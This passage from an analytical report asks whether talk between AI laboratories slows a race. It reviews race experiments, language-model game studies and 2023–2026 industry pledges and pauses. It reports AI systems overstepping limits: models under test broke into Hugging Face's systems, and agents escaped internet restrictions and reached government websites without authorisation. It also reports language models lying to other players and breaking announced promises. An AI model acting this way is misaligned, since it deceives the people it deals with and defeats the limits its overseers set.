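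Voluntary agreements could lose their advantage at low risk if a setback also harmed the public, because a regulator might then be right to stop the racing they permit when the risk is below 33 per cent. In the model, laboratories can also see whether a partner has cheated. If reports were wrong 10 per cent of the time, as in Konstanz, a partner or institution that acted on every report would punish an honest laboratory in one round out of ten.

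### Where non-binding talk ends

Han and colleagues call the sanctions essential, and describe their agreements as closer to enforceable law than to voluntary guidelines, or soft law. Judging by the payoffs, without sanctions a laboratory would gain by cheating on a partner that keeps its word whenever the risk is below 67 per cent, the point at which the race changes from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game.

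In the model, developers without an agreement race between 67 and 78 per cent, but two that believed each other's promises would have no reason to break them, even without a penalty, so non-binding talk could be enough. Between 33 and 67 per cent, a laboratory that moves once and feels no guilt will break its promise, and only a penalty or the prospect of future dealings can stop it.

More competitors could make matters worse. Han and colleagues note that, as the number of developers grows, the range of risk levels at which all of them are voluntarily careful disappears.

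Han and colleagues suggest that damage to a cheat's public reputation could serve as a penalty even without a court to impose one, which would make a pledge a way of tying a laboratory's hands. Such a pledge is not strictly cheap talk, but it would be almost as weak if the loss of reputation were small. At a risk of 50 per cent, cheating on an honest partner brings in 25 points more than keeping the agreement, which is a quarter of the prize. To be deterred, a laboratory would have to expect to lose more than that in customers, staff or investment if it broke its promise.

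## Experiments and simulations set in an AI race

In most of the experiments described so far, people played for points or money, with no story about companies developing a dangerous technology. A few studies set their games in an AI race, but none directly tests whether communication between AI laboratories slows a race. The experiment with the best controls did not let players communicate, and the simulations and role-playing exercises that include communication have weaker controls.

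### A race in silence

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han had 340 people complete an online race in pairs. Each person played a company competing for "technological supremacy" (the instructions didn't mention AI). Each round, both players chose simultaneously between Safe development, which moved their company forward by 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved it by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds and had a 0.2 probability of ending after the fifth and each later round, so the average race lasted nine rounds. Players could see each other's past choices, progress and accumulated risk, but could not send messages.

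The company that was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and companies that tied split the prize. Only a company that won or tied risked a setback, which wiped out everything it had earned in the race. Each group of players had a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, and a player's risk was that maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe. For example, if the maximum was 60 per cent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six of nine rounds faced a 40 per cent risk.

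The table gives the expected points of a player who makes the same choice in every round against a rival who does so too.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 5 | 109 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 5 | 49 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 5 | 12 | 7 |

At 10 per cent, Unsafe is better whatever the rival does, and two Unsafe players earn slightly more than two Safe ones. At 60 and 90 per cent, the choice between the two plans is an assurance game. At 60 per cent, Safe is the better plan if the rival has more than about a 68 per cent chance of being Safe, and at 90 per cent a 3 per cent chance is enough.

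From the second round on, the 90 per cent and 60 per cent groups both chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted, before collecting any data, that people would be more careful at 90 per cent. They had also expected people's taste for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, to influence how often they chose Unsafe, but that prediction failed too.

People chose Unsafe more often when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, doing so 64 per cent of the time. But the researchers added this group later, after seeing that behaviour differed from their model's predictions. South Africans made up 69 per cent of it, compared with 23 per cent of the group with a maximum risk of 60 per cent. Nationality didn't significantly predict people's choices, but the comparison is still weaker than one between groups formed at random at the same time.

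People may have raced even at 90 per cent partly because a player doesn't have to choose Unsafe in every round. Against a rival who is always Safe, a single Unsafe round puts the player half a step ahead at the finish and wins the whole prize. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, this carries a 10 per cent chance of a setback and yields about 99 points on average, compared with 59 for staying level. So greed is stronger in the real game than in the table, and a player who fully trusts the rival to be Safe has a good reason to choose Unsafe once.

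### What the players reacted to

The other results are exploratory, because the researchers looked for them after their predictions had failed. The clearest is that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In one version of the statistical model, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.9 times as high after an Unsafe choice by the rival as after a Safe one (a log-odds coefficient of 0.64). In a version that also allows for the player's own first move, they were 1.8 times as high (a coefficient of 0.61). If a player had an even chance of choosing Unsafe after a Safe choice by the rival, the chance after an Unsafe one would be about 65 per cent.

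The reaction may be smaller than that, because some pairs race hard throughout, and a rival's last move partly reflects what sort of pair it is. The researchers had planned in advance another model that gives each pair its own baseline. In that model the coefficient is only 0.28, which multiplies the odds of choosing Unsafe by 1.3 and narrowly misses statistical significance. Its estimates imply that a typical player who was level with the rival chose Unsafe a little over 60 per cent of the time after both had chosen Safe, and about 70 per cent of the time after only the rival had chosen Unsafe.

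The evidence that falling behind leads people to race is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, so those who were behind raced more. This effect is barely significant in the version of the analysis that controls for the first move (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.11). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect is slightly in the opposite direction.

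To interpret these patterns, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model in which players copy successful plans. Some plans are always Safe or always Unsafe, and the others copy the rival's last move. The model fits the data best when a plan's success has little effect on whether players copy it. At the best fit, a player comparing two plans that differ by 10 points adopts the better one only 52.5 per cent of the time. The model reproduces the small differences between the groups, but most of the behaviour in it is noise.

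### What this implies about reassurance

If people race partly because their rival has just raced, a message that prevents the first Unsafe round could also prevent some later ones. Messages may work best before the race starts, when neither player has a record to judge the other by. A message after an Unsafe round could also help if it persuaded the rival that the sender was going back to Safe, much as repeated chats helped players in Konstanz explain apparent defections.

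However, players who had just seen their rival being careful still raced more often than not. A promise of care would have to persuade them more than actual care did. It could do so if they raced because they feared what the rival would do next, which past conduct doesn't settle, but it would do little if they wanted to get half a step ahead. The experiment can't separate these motives, though the researchers asked players afterwards to explain their choices in writing, and those answers might help.

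The payoffs suggest that a promise to be Safe as long as the rival is Safe is harder to exploit than a promise to be Safe whatever the rival does. The unconditional promise gives the rival an incentive to play Unsafe and take a half-step lead. With the conditional promise, the sender can answer one Unsafe round with another and draw level, unless the race ends first.

The race probably makes reassurance look less useful than it would be between laboratories, for two reasons. First, players' risk depended only on their own choices, so a rival's carelessness never put them in danger, and a player who lost the race faced no setback. If a careless winner could harm everyone, a laboratory would have more to lose by provoking its rival. Second, the players had accurate, immediate information about each other, which laboratories lack, so messages could add less.

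In other respects the experiment probably makes restraint look easier than it would be in a real race. Each player decided alone, and groups tend to compete harder than individuals. The players had no investors or colleagues to answer to, and the prize was £2. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest testing transparency, commitments and coordinated slowdowns in future versions. A simple start would be to let half of the pairs chat before the first round, which would test this report's question more directly than any experiment described so far.

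### Language models in the same race

Language models are cheaper than human participants, and researchers have started to use them as players. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven models play the same two-player race, again without communication, and compared the results with the human data.

The models differed widely in how often they chose Unsafe over the first five rounds. The rate was 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5, 54 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano and 73 to 83 per cent for three Gemini models. People chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. Someone who simulated an AI race with one of these models could therefore conclude that laboratories are cautious or reckless, depending on the model.

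Even a model with a realistic average can behave unlike people. The researchers sorted the first five rounds into eleven common patterns of play. People showed all eleven, while every game by Claude Opus 5 fell into two. The model also chose Unsafe almost always at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, whereas people's rate differed by only 8 percentage points between the two. Sixty games by one model therefore resemble sixty games by one person more than games by sixty different people.

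The prompt mattered even more than the choice of model. In some games, Pham and colleagues added a description of the company's executive, ranging from very cautious to very fond of risk. Going from the most cautious description to the most risk-loving one raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among people, by contrast, measured risk preference had almost no relation to how they played. Describing a chief executive in the prompt may therefore decide the result in advance.

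A model can also play plausibly without understanding the game. When the researchers tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out the new state of the race after a round only 22 per cent of the time and an expected payoff only 17 per cent. Larger models may do better, but researchers who don't check a model's understanding could mistake its errors for strategy.

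### Language models that can talk

*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) tests communication between language models in a game that isn't about AI. Four models, Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3, played a stag hunt, also called the assurance game. If all four hunted the stag, each got 10 points. If any hunted a hare instead, the hare hunters got 3 points each and the stag hunters got nothing.

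Without messages, the models never cooperated. When each could first broadcast a single non-binding word, they cooperated 96.7 per cent of the time. In cooperative rounds, 73 per cent of the messages were "stag". In groups of two pairs of related models, messages raised cooperation from 52 to 100 per cent. At such high rates, nearly every model that announced "stag" must have then chosen it.

The size of this effect depends a lot on the payoffs. A model that plans to hunt a hare gets 3 points whatever the others do, so it has no reason to lie about its plan. Aumann's objection to cheap talk therefore doesn't apply here. In the Manchester experiment, messages helped far less when players gained by misleading their partners. Laboratories are closer to that case, because a laboratory that races gains if its rivals hold back.

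Part of the improvement could also come from the prompts rather than the words the models exchanged. An extra prompt told the models with messages to choose a word that would "help you coordinate with others to achieve the best outcome for yourself", which suggested that coordination was the aim. The models without messages received no such advice. Madmoun and Lahlou also don't report how many stag hunts they ran.

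Madmoun and Lahlou found a more mixed effect in a public goods game, where four models decided how much of 20 tokens to contribute to a shared pot and could then pay to punish one another. When the pot was multiplied by 1.6, talk raised contributions from 48 to 71 per cent but reduced average earnings from 184 to 128 tokens. They explain that models which signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment.

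That explanation may be unnecessary. When the pot was multiplied by 4, models that could communicate contributed everything and earned 480 tokens, which the paper calls optimal. Under the stated rules, contributing everything should earn 80 tokens per round, or 800 over the game's ten rounds, so 480 is the total for six rounds. If the games with communication were shorter than those without, the lower earnings at the smaller multiplier don't show that communication did any harm.

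Cooperation also seems to depend on who can hear the messages. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), groups of language models cooperated 59 per cent of the time without communication, 70 per cent with private messages only, and 92 per cent when they could send public messages, with or without private ones. One model, Gemini, cooperated less with private messages (31.5 per cent) than without communication (55.5 per cent). The paper's explanation is that private messages allow side deals and promises that nobody can enforce, while public messages create norms that the models follow. This is weak evidence that public statements would do more for cooperation between laboratories than private calls between their chief executives.

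Qwen was the exception, cooperating only 62 per cent of the time even with every channel open. The researchers recorded it lying while defecting at a rate of 20 per cent in that condition and 34 per cent with public messages alone. A group of models can therefore have a high average cooperation rate even when one of them uses the channel to deceive the others.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do what they announce. Nine models played six different one-off games in which every player had publicly announced a move. The models broke these promises in 56.6 per cent of cases, usually without mentioning this in their reasoning. In games with only two options, they took more than 70 per cent of the opportunities to gain by breaking their word.

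But the researchers assigned these promises to the models, using every possible combination of announcements, including some that no sensible player would make. For example, they counted a model as lying if it was assigned an announcement that it would overfish a lake and then held back. Shi and colleagues expect that models would also break promises they chose themselves, but the experiments on people give a reason to doubt this. Vanberg's students kept their own promises more often than those they had inherited from someone else. In the chats between students and GPT-5.2 described earlier, the players kept nearly all the conditional promises to cooperate that they had written themselves.

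In one 2026 simulation of an AI race, versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek each play the company that developed them, under the governments of the United States and China. In each simulated year, a company can send its rivals a few hundred words before it acts. The simulation's developers ran dozens of games, each lasting three simulated years, and found more cooperation in games with more messages. Other language models, acting as judges, also scored those games higher for general prosperity.

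The simulation's setting is relevant, but its result is hard to interpret. The players decided for themselves how much to write, so the more cooperative ones may simply have written more. They were also always truthful about their actions, so the simulation doesn't capture the main problem with non-binding talk, which is that it can be false. A company in the simulation can buy computing power, lobby or attack a competitor's influence, but it cannot choose to delay a model or spend more on safety. The developers describe the project as a proof of concept and say they need more runs before drawing conclusions.

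Even a well-designed simulation of this kind would be weak evidence about laboratories run by people. A language model has no savings, career or colleagues at stake, and its training text probably included a lot about how players are supposed to behave in a stag hunt. A company played by a single model also has no internal disagreements, even though these seem to matter a good deal for whether a company keeps a promise. Simulations are more useful for finding flaws in an experiment's design before researchers pay people to take part, or for noticing possibilities to test on people, such as a difference between public and private messages.

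### Role-playing exercises

In role-playing exercises, people talk as freely as they would in real negotiations. The best documented exercise is Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play governments and technology companies during the development of radically transformative AI. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI*, typically four teams sit around a table with cards and dice, and a full game takes four to five hours.

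*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) summarises what three senior facilitators learned from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. In these games, a race usually develops between the companies, which stress safety to governments but often give it low priority internally. As in Aumann's objection, a government that hears the same assurance from every company learns little about which companies mean it.

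Teams do reach agreements, and the facilitators report that good outcomes almost always require coordination between players who have strong reasons to compete. But cooperation is hard to achieve and usually happens only when a government imposes it, by partnering with the companies or nationalising them. Even after players agree to slow down and focus on safety, they struggle to trust each other and often deceive each other. Theft of models or algorithmic secrets through espionage was also among the most frequent events across the games, so a team may be negotiating with a rival that is stealing from it.

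The facilitators' account supports the view that talk alone rarely restrains a race, but it can't show how much talk contributes. Players could talk in every game, so there are no games without communication to compare with. The paper doesn't count how many agreements players made or broke. It relies on what the facilitators remembered and chose to emphasise when an expert interviewer questioned them, and they probably remembered betrayals more readily than agreements that held.

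The game's design also encourages certain outcomes. It starts from conditions that resemble a race, and its creators built it partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. The facilitators who reported the results had spent years running the game, and they say the experience made them more worried about where a race could lead. Their conclusions may still be right, but players who see competition and betrayal in the game may be responding to its rules as much as to each other.

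Players have less reason to keep their word than chief executives do. The game ends in an afternoon, and players don't have to deal with the team they deceived afterward, whereas a real company has a reputation to protect. Some players may also deceive others because it makes for a better story. But a broken agreement in the game does the victim no real harm, so players may be more trusting than a company would be when they make agreements. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

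Facilitators could turn the exercise into an experiment by randomly choosing which company teams may speak privately and recording how much each team spends on safety. If they had split their 43 games into two equal groups, only a difference of roughly 30 percentage points or more in how often the companies slowed down would have been distinguishable from chance. At four to five hours per game, Gruetzemacher and colleagues would need years to detect an effect as small as some of those in the student experiments.

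## What AI laboratories have told one another, and what followed

Since at least 2018, when OpenAI pledged to assist a safer rival, AI laboratories have made promises that their rivals could hear. The record can't isolate the effect of these promises as an experiment could, because we can't observe the same years without them. It does show whether each promise depended on what rivals did, how far outsiders could check it, and what the laboratories did afterward.

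### Early promises and an exchange of tests

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the White House that they would test models before release, share information about risks and protect their models from theft. No company's promise depended on another's. Nine more companies joined over the following year. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 on their public conduct. The average was 53 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent. For protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, the average was 17 per cent. A low score could mean that a company did little or that it disclosed little, and companies have good reason not to describe their security in public.

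At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish the level of risk at which they would stop developing or releasing a model. They had until a summit in Paris the following February, and some missed the deadline. Anyone can check whether a company has published such a policy, but no one will know whether it would stop until it reaches that level of risk with a rival close behind.

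In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results. The exchange was small, but it let each company check the other's models instead of taking its word. The tests focused on models already in public use, so they came too late to delay those models' launch. The competition lawyer Felstead suggests in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) that the two companies may have left out unreleased models for fear of attracting regulators' attention. Six large companies, including these two, also share information through an industry association, the Frontier Model Forum. Very little is public about how this works, as Felstead points out in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025).

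### A pledge withdrawn, and a letter from employees

Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic then dropped the pledge and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic had originally promised to pause regardless of what its rivals did. Under its new position, whether it would pause depended on how far behind its rivals were, not on how careful they were. A rival that had caught up could therefore expect Anthropic to keep going, even if that rival was being careful. The change is some evidence that a promise to pause unconditionally is hard to sustain in a close race, although Anthropic withdrew the promise openly instead of breaking it.

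By June, Anthropic was arguing that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced AI development, according to Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety*. Anthropic did not commit itself to anything by saying this, but it signaled to rivals that it would welcome a slowdown that included them.

In July, employees of several laboratories jointly made a similar request. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,200 people signed. They asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They wanted the ability to slow down if necessary, rather than a pause, and said that every company and country is under pressure not to slow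 down alone.

The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Comments from other signatories show how little the group had agreed on. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at the start-up Thinking Machines, saw the main value in building shared awareness that coordination was needed.

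Schulman's point is the most relevant to racing. The letter bound no company and required little of its signers, but it showed each laboratory that senior people at its rivals felt the same pressure and wanted a way out. A laboratory that races only out of fear needs to know this. The letter could not establish what those people would do if a way out existed.

### Amodei's essay and the replies

The same month, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

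In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued on 12 September that companies should improve their models more slowly, both because of the attack and because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors. He asked every leading company to act as if the Hugging Face incident had been its own. He used "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to make their models safe and that outsiders should confirm they had, not that training should halt.

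Amodei proposed three steps, and Anthropic committed only to the first, which was to let outside evaluators work inside the company. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), the evaluators would have desks, badges and company computers, and about as much access as Anthropic's risk teams. They could publish their conclusions without editorial control by Anthropic. The company could remove sensitive information, but it could not remove findings just because they were unfavourable.

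In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. In the third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei also limited how far he would go, warning that Chinese projects would pull ahead if American companies slowed down by more than their lead over Chinese developers.

The unconditional part of the plan therefore slowed nothing down. Infobae's main criticism is that Anthropic had agreed to let others watch it, while any real slowdown depended on other people. That is accurate, but Amodei also presents the evaluators as the way to verify any later commitment to slow down.

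*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the heads of three rival laboratories replied to the essay within nine hours. Elon Musk replied first and later qualified his reply, as reported in Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Mark Zuckerberg responded three days after the essay, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

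| Who replied | Public answer | New promise |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | Amodei is right, though research is unlikely to slow and companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public | None |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | The industry needs to pace the frontier | Outside evaluators inside OpenAI |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The direction is correct, but the details need work | None |
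| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Implied that an industry-wide slowdown isn't necessary, and pointed to Meta's delay of a model of its own | None |

Nobody named a date, a model to postpone or an amount of computing power to leave unused, so rivals learned nothing definite about how much OpenAI or Google would slow down. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan. Musk's qualification also matters, because holding back releases while continuing research is only a weak signal of restraint.

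Altman's promise was the only specific one, and it came two and a half hours after the essay appeared. This is the clearest case in the record of one laboratory publicly matching another's commitment. The commitment was fairly easy to match, since it did not require OpenAI to delay any training or release. Altman said that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI in recent weeks, so the essay may have affected the timing of his promise more than its content.

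### Private talks and a standards body

The laboratories had been talking in private before their quick public agreement on 12 September. On 15 September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been discussing safety for several weeks, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Asianet Newsable. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* also dates their talks on a joint organisation to before Amodei's essay. Some of the companies therefore already had reason to expect a friendly answer on 12 September.

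The idea for the organisation came from Hassabis. In July he had proposed an American body that would test the most powerful systems before release. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokers regulate themselves. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reports that he expected the industry to provide most of the money.

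Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the laboratories at first wanted federal oversight. By late September they were planning to go ahead without it and hoped to launch the standards authority by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. According to Business Today, Altman had reportedly told employees that the laboratories couldn't rely on the government to lead.

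With a common set of tests, the companies could promise something more definite than restraint. But without government oversight, they would be funding the body they answer to, and a member that disliked a result might be able to leave. Outsiders also saw a threat to competition. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the large American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He didn't dispute that AI needs guardrails, but asked who would write the rules and whose interests they would protect.

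On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord with President Trump, who had rejected calls for a slowdown earlier in the month. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes the accord's provisions for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Still, rivals that had given very different answers to Amodei, such as Meta and OpenAI, signed the same text. But an auditor can only check a company against some standard, and a company can pass an audit of its internal controls without limiting how fast it develops AI.

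### Why an agreement to slow down can look like collusion

Bloomberg's account suggests that the three-way talks concerned cooperation on safety rather than a broader agreement to slow down or stop. Antitrust law may be one reason for this narrower scope. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against collusion, prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts treat some of these agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever the motive. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

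If three laboratories agreed not to train a larger model before July, their customers would have to wait longer for better products. An agreement among three manufacturers to produce less would harm customers in a similar way. Felstead explains that a court could treat a coordinated pause as a restriction of output, one of the classic restraints the Act was meant to prevent. He also thinks such a pause could be the most practical and useful safety measure available. The laboratories would tell one another when a model failed a safety threshold, stop together, and resume once they had reduced the risk.

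A company that slows down on its own makes no agreement, so Section 1 doesn't apply to it. Felstead uses OpenAI's 2018 pledge to show how fine the distinction can be. A promise only to stop competing with a safer project might count as OpenAI's own decision. But OpenAI also promised to assist that project. The other company would presumably have to accept the help, and the two would then have an agreement to limit what one of them produces. Felstead adds that the pledge may never take effect, because OpenAI has not defined which projects would qualify or how close to success they would have to be.

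Courts would probably allow many forms of cooperation. Felstead worries that companies will avoid cooperating anyway, because an investigation is expensive and harms a company's reputation even if it wins. In 2024, Anthropic asked for official guidance on what cooperation the law permits. Later that year, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce antitrust law, withdrew their existing guidelines for cooperation between competitors.

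Felstead proposes several remedies. The two agencies could issue new guidelines that evaluate honest safety research under the rule of reason. A laboratory could also ask the Department of Justice to review a particular plan in advance. Congress could extend the exemption that lets companies share information about cyber threats so that it also covers dangers from advanced AI.

None of these would clearly protect a joint pause, so Felstead's boldest proposal is to amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. The Act gives joint research projects milder antitrust treatment, including a limit on damages, but excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead would allow restrictions that demonstrably reduce a risk, provided they are transparent, limited in time and subject to review. A pause that began when a dangerous capability was discovered and ended on a fixed date might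 qualify, but a general understanding that everyone should go a little slower would not.

The proposal before Congress in September, from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, was narrower. It would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Bloomberg reported that it had become part of the annual defence bill. As described, the proposal would let a laboratory warn its rivals that a new model had behaved dangerously, but it would not clearly let them agree on a response.

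Anthropic had proposed a limited waiver for coordination on safety. Lehane said that OpenAI didn't think the companies needed one for their current talks. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman similarly said OpenAI need not wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. The two companies may disagree less than it seems. Each can invite evaluators without the other's consent, and discussing test methods is very different from cutting output. Amodei's second step, a limit on the rate of progress, carries much more legal risk.

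The law therefore gives laboratories the most freedom when they speak vaguely. A chief executive can safely say that his company favours caution. An offer such as "We will slow down by two months if you do" would reassure a rival far more, because it specifies the action and the timing, but a prosecutor could read it as an invitation to collude. The September replies may be vague partly because of legal advice and partly because of a lack of commitment, and outsiders cannot easily tell which.

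### What the laboratories did next

OpenAI acted first, stopping the training and evaluation of its most capable models later in September. It has since said that this seriously hurt its competitive position. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* reports that the pause followed a series of security breaches. In one, an agent in training got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. In another, agents gained unauthorised access to government websites. At the end of November it was still unclear whether the pause was over.

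OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the flagship model it had planned to release in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, quoted by the Chinese journalist 梁 (2026) in *你放假，AI在进化*, said the model had fallen short of the company's threshold for both staying within its authorised limits and telling users clearly what it had done. OpenAI instead released an agent that works around the clock and a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which it said came close to Astra in coding and computer use for a fifth of the price. These releases reduced the business it gave up by withholding Astra.

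Anthropic began to keep its promise on evaluators in October, when it agreed to an independent assessment by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. In November, METR published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The findings gave outsiders information about the company's internal pace that they could hardly have measured themselves.

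The evaluators may still see less than Amodei promised. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about the AI industry, praises the commitment in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, published in his newsletter, thezvi. But he finds that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators as much access as an employee has, because even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect. If he is right, a laboratory could still do some of its most important work without the evaluators seeing it, and a rival would have to allow for that.

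The first announcement of slower development came on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei proposed principles for legislation and said that Anthropic had voluntarily put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if security and alignment had not improved enough by January.

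*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company was also transferring more than 100 technical employees from the teams that make models more capable, partly to work on alignment. The transfers are more informative than the postponement alone, because a company that planned to race would want those people preparing for January. Anthropic also said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

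Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop future ones, except for safety work. Amodei wants the law to require all companies to wait 60 to 90 days, roughly four to six times as long as his own company will. Anthropic is taking a small step alone and offering to take a larger one if its rivals have to take it too, which resembles conditional cooperation.

How much Anthropic gave up is hard to judge. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile but fairly detailed account of the essay, reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up half of it. But smaller-scale research continued and would recover part of the lost time, according to the essay's notes as reported in UA.News' *OpenAI and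 Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Rivals also can't see when Anthropic would have started without the delay, though they can see that it has paused the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse.

A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a statement of their own. They proposed limiting how much more intelligent than people AI systems may become, and letting companies relax the limits as they gained confidence in their safety methods. They also wanted common standards so that a careful company would not fall behind a careless one, the concern this report calls the fear motive.

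But they suggested no way of enforcing the limits, and measuring them would be difficult, so two laboratories could agree to a limit and then disagree about whether either had exceeded it. One measure they favoured is perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. Pachocki conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. OpenAI's supporting figures came from its own internal code, so nobody outside the company could verify them.

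Google, meanwhile, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and said that the last one ranked first on an index of coding agents. Hassabis's endorsement of pacing did not stop Google from releasing new models while two of its main rivals were holding some back. Google may have trained these models before he endorsed pacing, however, and frequent releases don't prove that it cut its safety tests.

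### Whether talk caused the pauses

Security incidents alone explain much of OpenAI's behaviour. Its August pause came before Amodei's essay, and its September pause followed new breaches. It attributed the decision on Astra to test results. The September pause also followed the public exchange with Amodei, which may have made pausing easier. An OpenAI executive who wanted to stop could have pointed out that the main competitor had just called for everyone to slow down, but nothing in the record shows that anyone at OpenAI used this argument.

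Anthropic's November delay is a better candidate for an effect of communication, since Amodei denies that an incident caused it. It came eleven weeks after he had urged the whole industry to slow down. On the evening of his first essay, the former Trump official David Sacks publicly dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he wrote, people would know that the appeal was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favoured the companies. Amodei would have looked insincere if Anthropic had then trained its next model on schedule. If that was why Anthropic delayed, his words affected its conduct by putting his own reputation at stake rather than by reassuring a rival.

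The Hugging Face attack may also have played a part in the delay, because Amodei gave it as a reason for his call. Incidents and talk therefore overlap as causes. All the companies learned of an attack by one company's models, and the essays used it to argue for restraint at the others.

Talk can slow the race as a whole only if one laboratory's restraint leads to restraint at another. There is little sign of this so far. OpenAI answered Anthropic's delay by describing a pause it had begun two months earlier. Companies' statements about a general slowdown also did not match their conduct well. Zuckerberg resisted a slowdown although Meta had delayed a model, while Hassabis supported one and Google released four models. The comparison is weak because it covers so few companies, but it gives rivals no reason to expect that a laboratory that endorses a slowdown will slow down itself.

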